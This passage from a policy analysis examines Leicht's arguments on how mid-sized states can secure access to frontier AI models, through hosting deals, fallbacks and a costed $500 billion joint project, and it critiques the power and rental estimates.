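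An obvious objection is the order against Fable 5, which applied only to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew the model from Americans too, so a host would have been no worse off than they were, and Leicht therefore calls the objection a red herring. But a company that knew its customers' nationality could obey the next such order by cutting off the host country alone, and its contract with the host would not entitle it to refuse.

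Leicht replies that Washington would rarely deny allies a model that any American firm can buy. To get more dangerous models, the host's companies and agencies would have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. This is plausible, but the June order covered both allies and rivals.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* also considers what an importing state can do if a supplier abuses its position. The state can counter high prices by signing with competing suppliers and using software that lets it switch models. It can counter a squeeze on supply by drawing on data centres in several countries, including its own. It can't fully protect itself against a complete cut-off. Leicht recommends secure national computers for the most sensitive uses, and a weaker model from a friendly developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

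### Leicht's price for a joint project

*The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) estimates that mid-sized states would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model together.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep political support, such as cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computers and public supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 |
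| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht describes these as informed guesses, and the power estimate may be too low. The plan is to run about 3 million Blackwell-class chips on 5–6 gigawatts, but at the Carnegie model's ratio of 39,000 chips to 100 megawatts, that many chips would need about 7.7 gigawatts. The $25 billion rental budget is also modest. At $2.4 billion a year for each 100 megawatts, it would rent about 500 megawatts for two years, less than a tenth of the planned capacity.

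A single 100-megawatt site would hold about 1.3% of those chips. Leicht argues that such half measures are not worth taking to gain sovereignty. The argument is that importing American models is cheaper while they stay available, and a second-rate model won't make up for the loss if they don't. This seems too strong, because a ministry that lost its American model would much rather have a year-old one than none. Leicht's own advice to importers includes a fallback of that kind.

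Even the $500 billion project would depend on American chips, and at first on American coding agents. Leicht proposes that the members threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need, so that Nvidia would press Washington to let it keep selling to them. The US might also offer individual members a better deal to leave, so each would have to commit its money irrevocably at the start.

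Leicht doubts that governments will agree to any of this, and would favour it only if they became willing and Washington blocked the hosting deals. He expects that waiting six months to find out would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

### Who pays if a promise is broken

Each route relies on someone else keeping a promise, and the losses fall on different people if they don't.

| Route | What stays exposed | Who pays if the promise is broken |
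|---|---|---|
| Rent throughout | The whole run, to the provider and the governments that can give it orders | The project, in lost time and any rent paid in advance |
| Build and wait | The opening date and the supply of chips | The members' taxpayers, who own an unfinished or outdated site |
| Rent until the site opens | The run to the provider for two to four years, then the supply of new chips | The members' taxpayers, at $200 million for each month the site is late |
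| Host in return for access | The supply of models and updates | Businesses and public services that rely on the models |

If a host country lost access to the model under a hosting deal, its treasury might lose little, because the company paid for the building. But the country would have given up land and scarce electricity, and its firms would have reorganised their work around a model they could no longer use. The country could retaliate by taxing the data centre or cutting its power, but that would hurt the company more than the government that may have ordered it to cut off access.

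A host could ask for a firmer guarantee than a promise, such as the right to run a share of the chips itself. A tenth of a one-gigawatt campus would give it the 100 megawatts in Carnegie's model, and it could keep using those chips if the company withdrew its models. That share would be worth about $2.4 billion a year at on-demand prices, so only a host whose site could come online very quickly could expect a company to agree.
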